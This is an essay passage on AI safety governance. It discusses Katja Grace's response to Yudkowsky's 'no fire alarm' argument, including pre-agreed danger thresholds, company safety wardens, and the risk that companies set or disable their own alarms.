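Yudkowsky looks for an event in the progress of AI that would alert everyone. Grace points out that fire alarms are human inventions, not natural events. Somebody chose how much smoke should set off the siren, and somebody else decided that people should leave when they hear it. If AI has no alarm, that is partly because nobody has built one.

She suggests choosing measurable signs of danger and getting respected authorities to agree in advance on how to respond to each. Because they would do this long before an emergency, they wouldn't have to look frightened. She also proposes that AI companies have something like a fire warden, a person inside the company with the authority to stop a project. Half-jokingly, she imagines sirens that would sound from every building when developers reach GPT-7 and continue until someone has checked that it is safe.

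The commenter who doubted that people can coordinate without common knowledge could accept all this. If alarms exist only where somebody has paid for them, new and disputed risks are the least likely to have one.

Fire safety also shows that installing an alarm isn't enough. Hardly anyone recognised the three-pulse signal, and an AI warning level that only specialists understand could have the same problem. Grace says the measure of risk behind an AI alarm needn't be accurate, and for a single alarm she may be right, since even a false one gives people a reason to stop and look. But an alarm that was repeatedly false would be much harder to keep in use. A resident who leaves because of burnt toast loses a quarter of an hour, while an AI company that halts a project could lose its lead, so it would have a strong reason to raise the threshold or switch the alarm off.

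It also matters who does the measuring. A company that tests its own models and decides for itself whether the results call for a halt could choose what to test, much as the contractor at Wang Fuk Court could choose which netting the inspectors burned in their tests.
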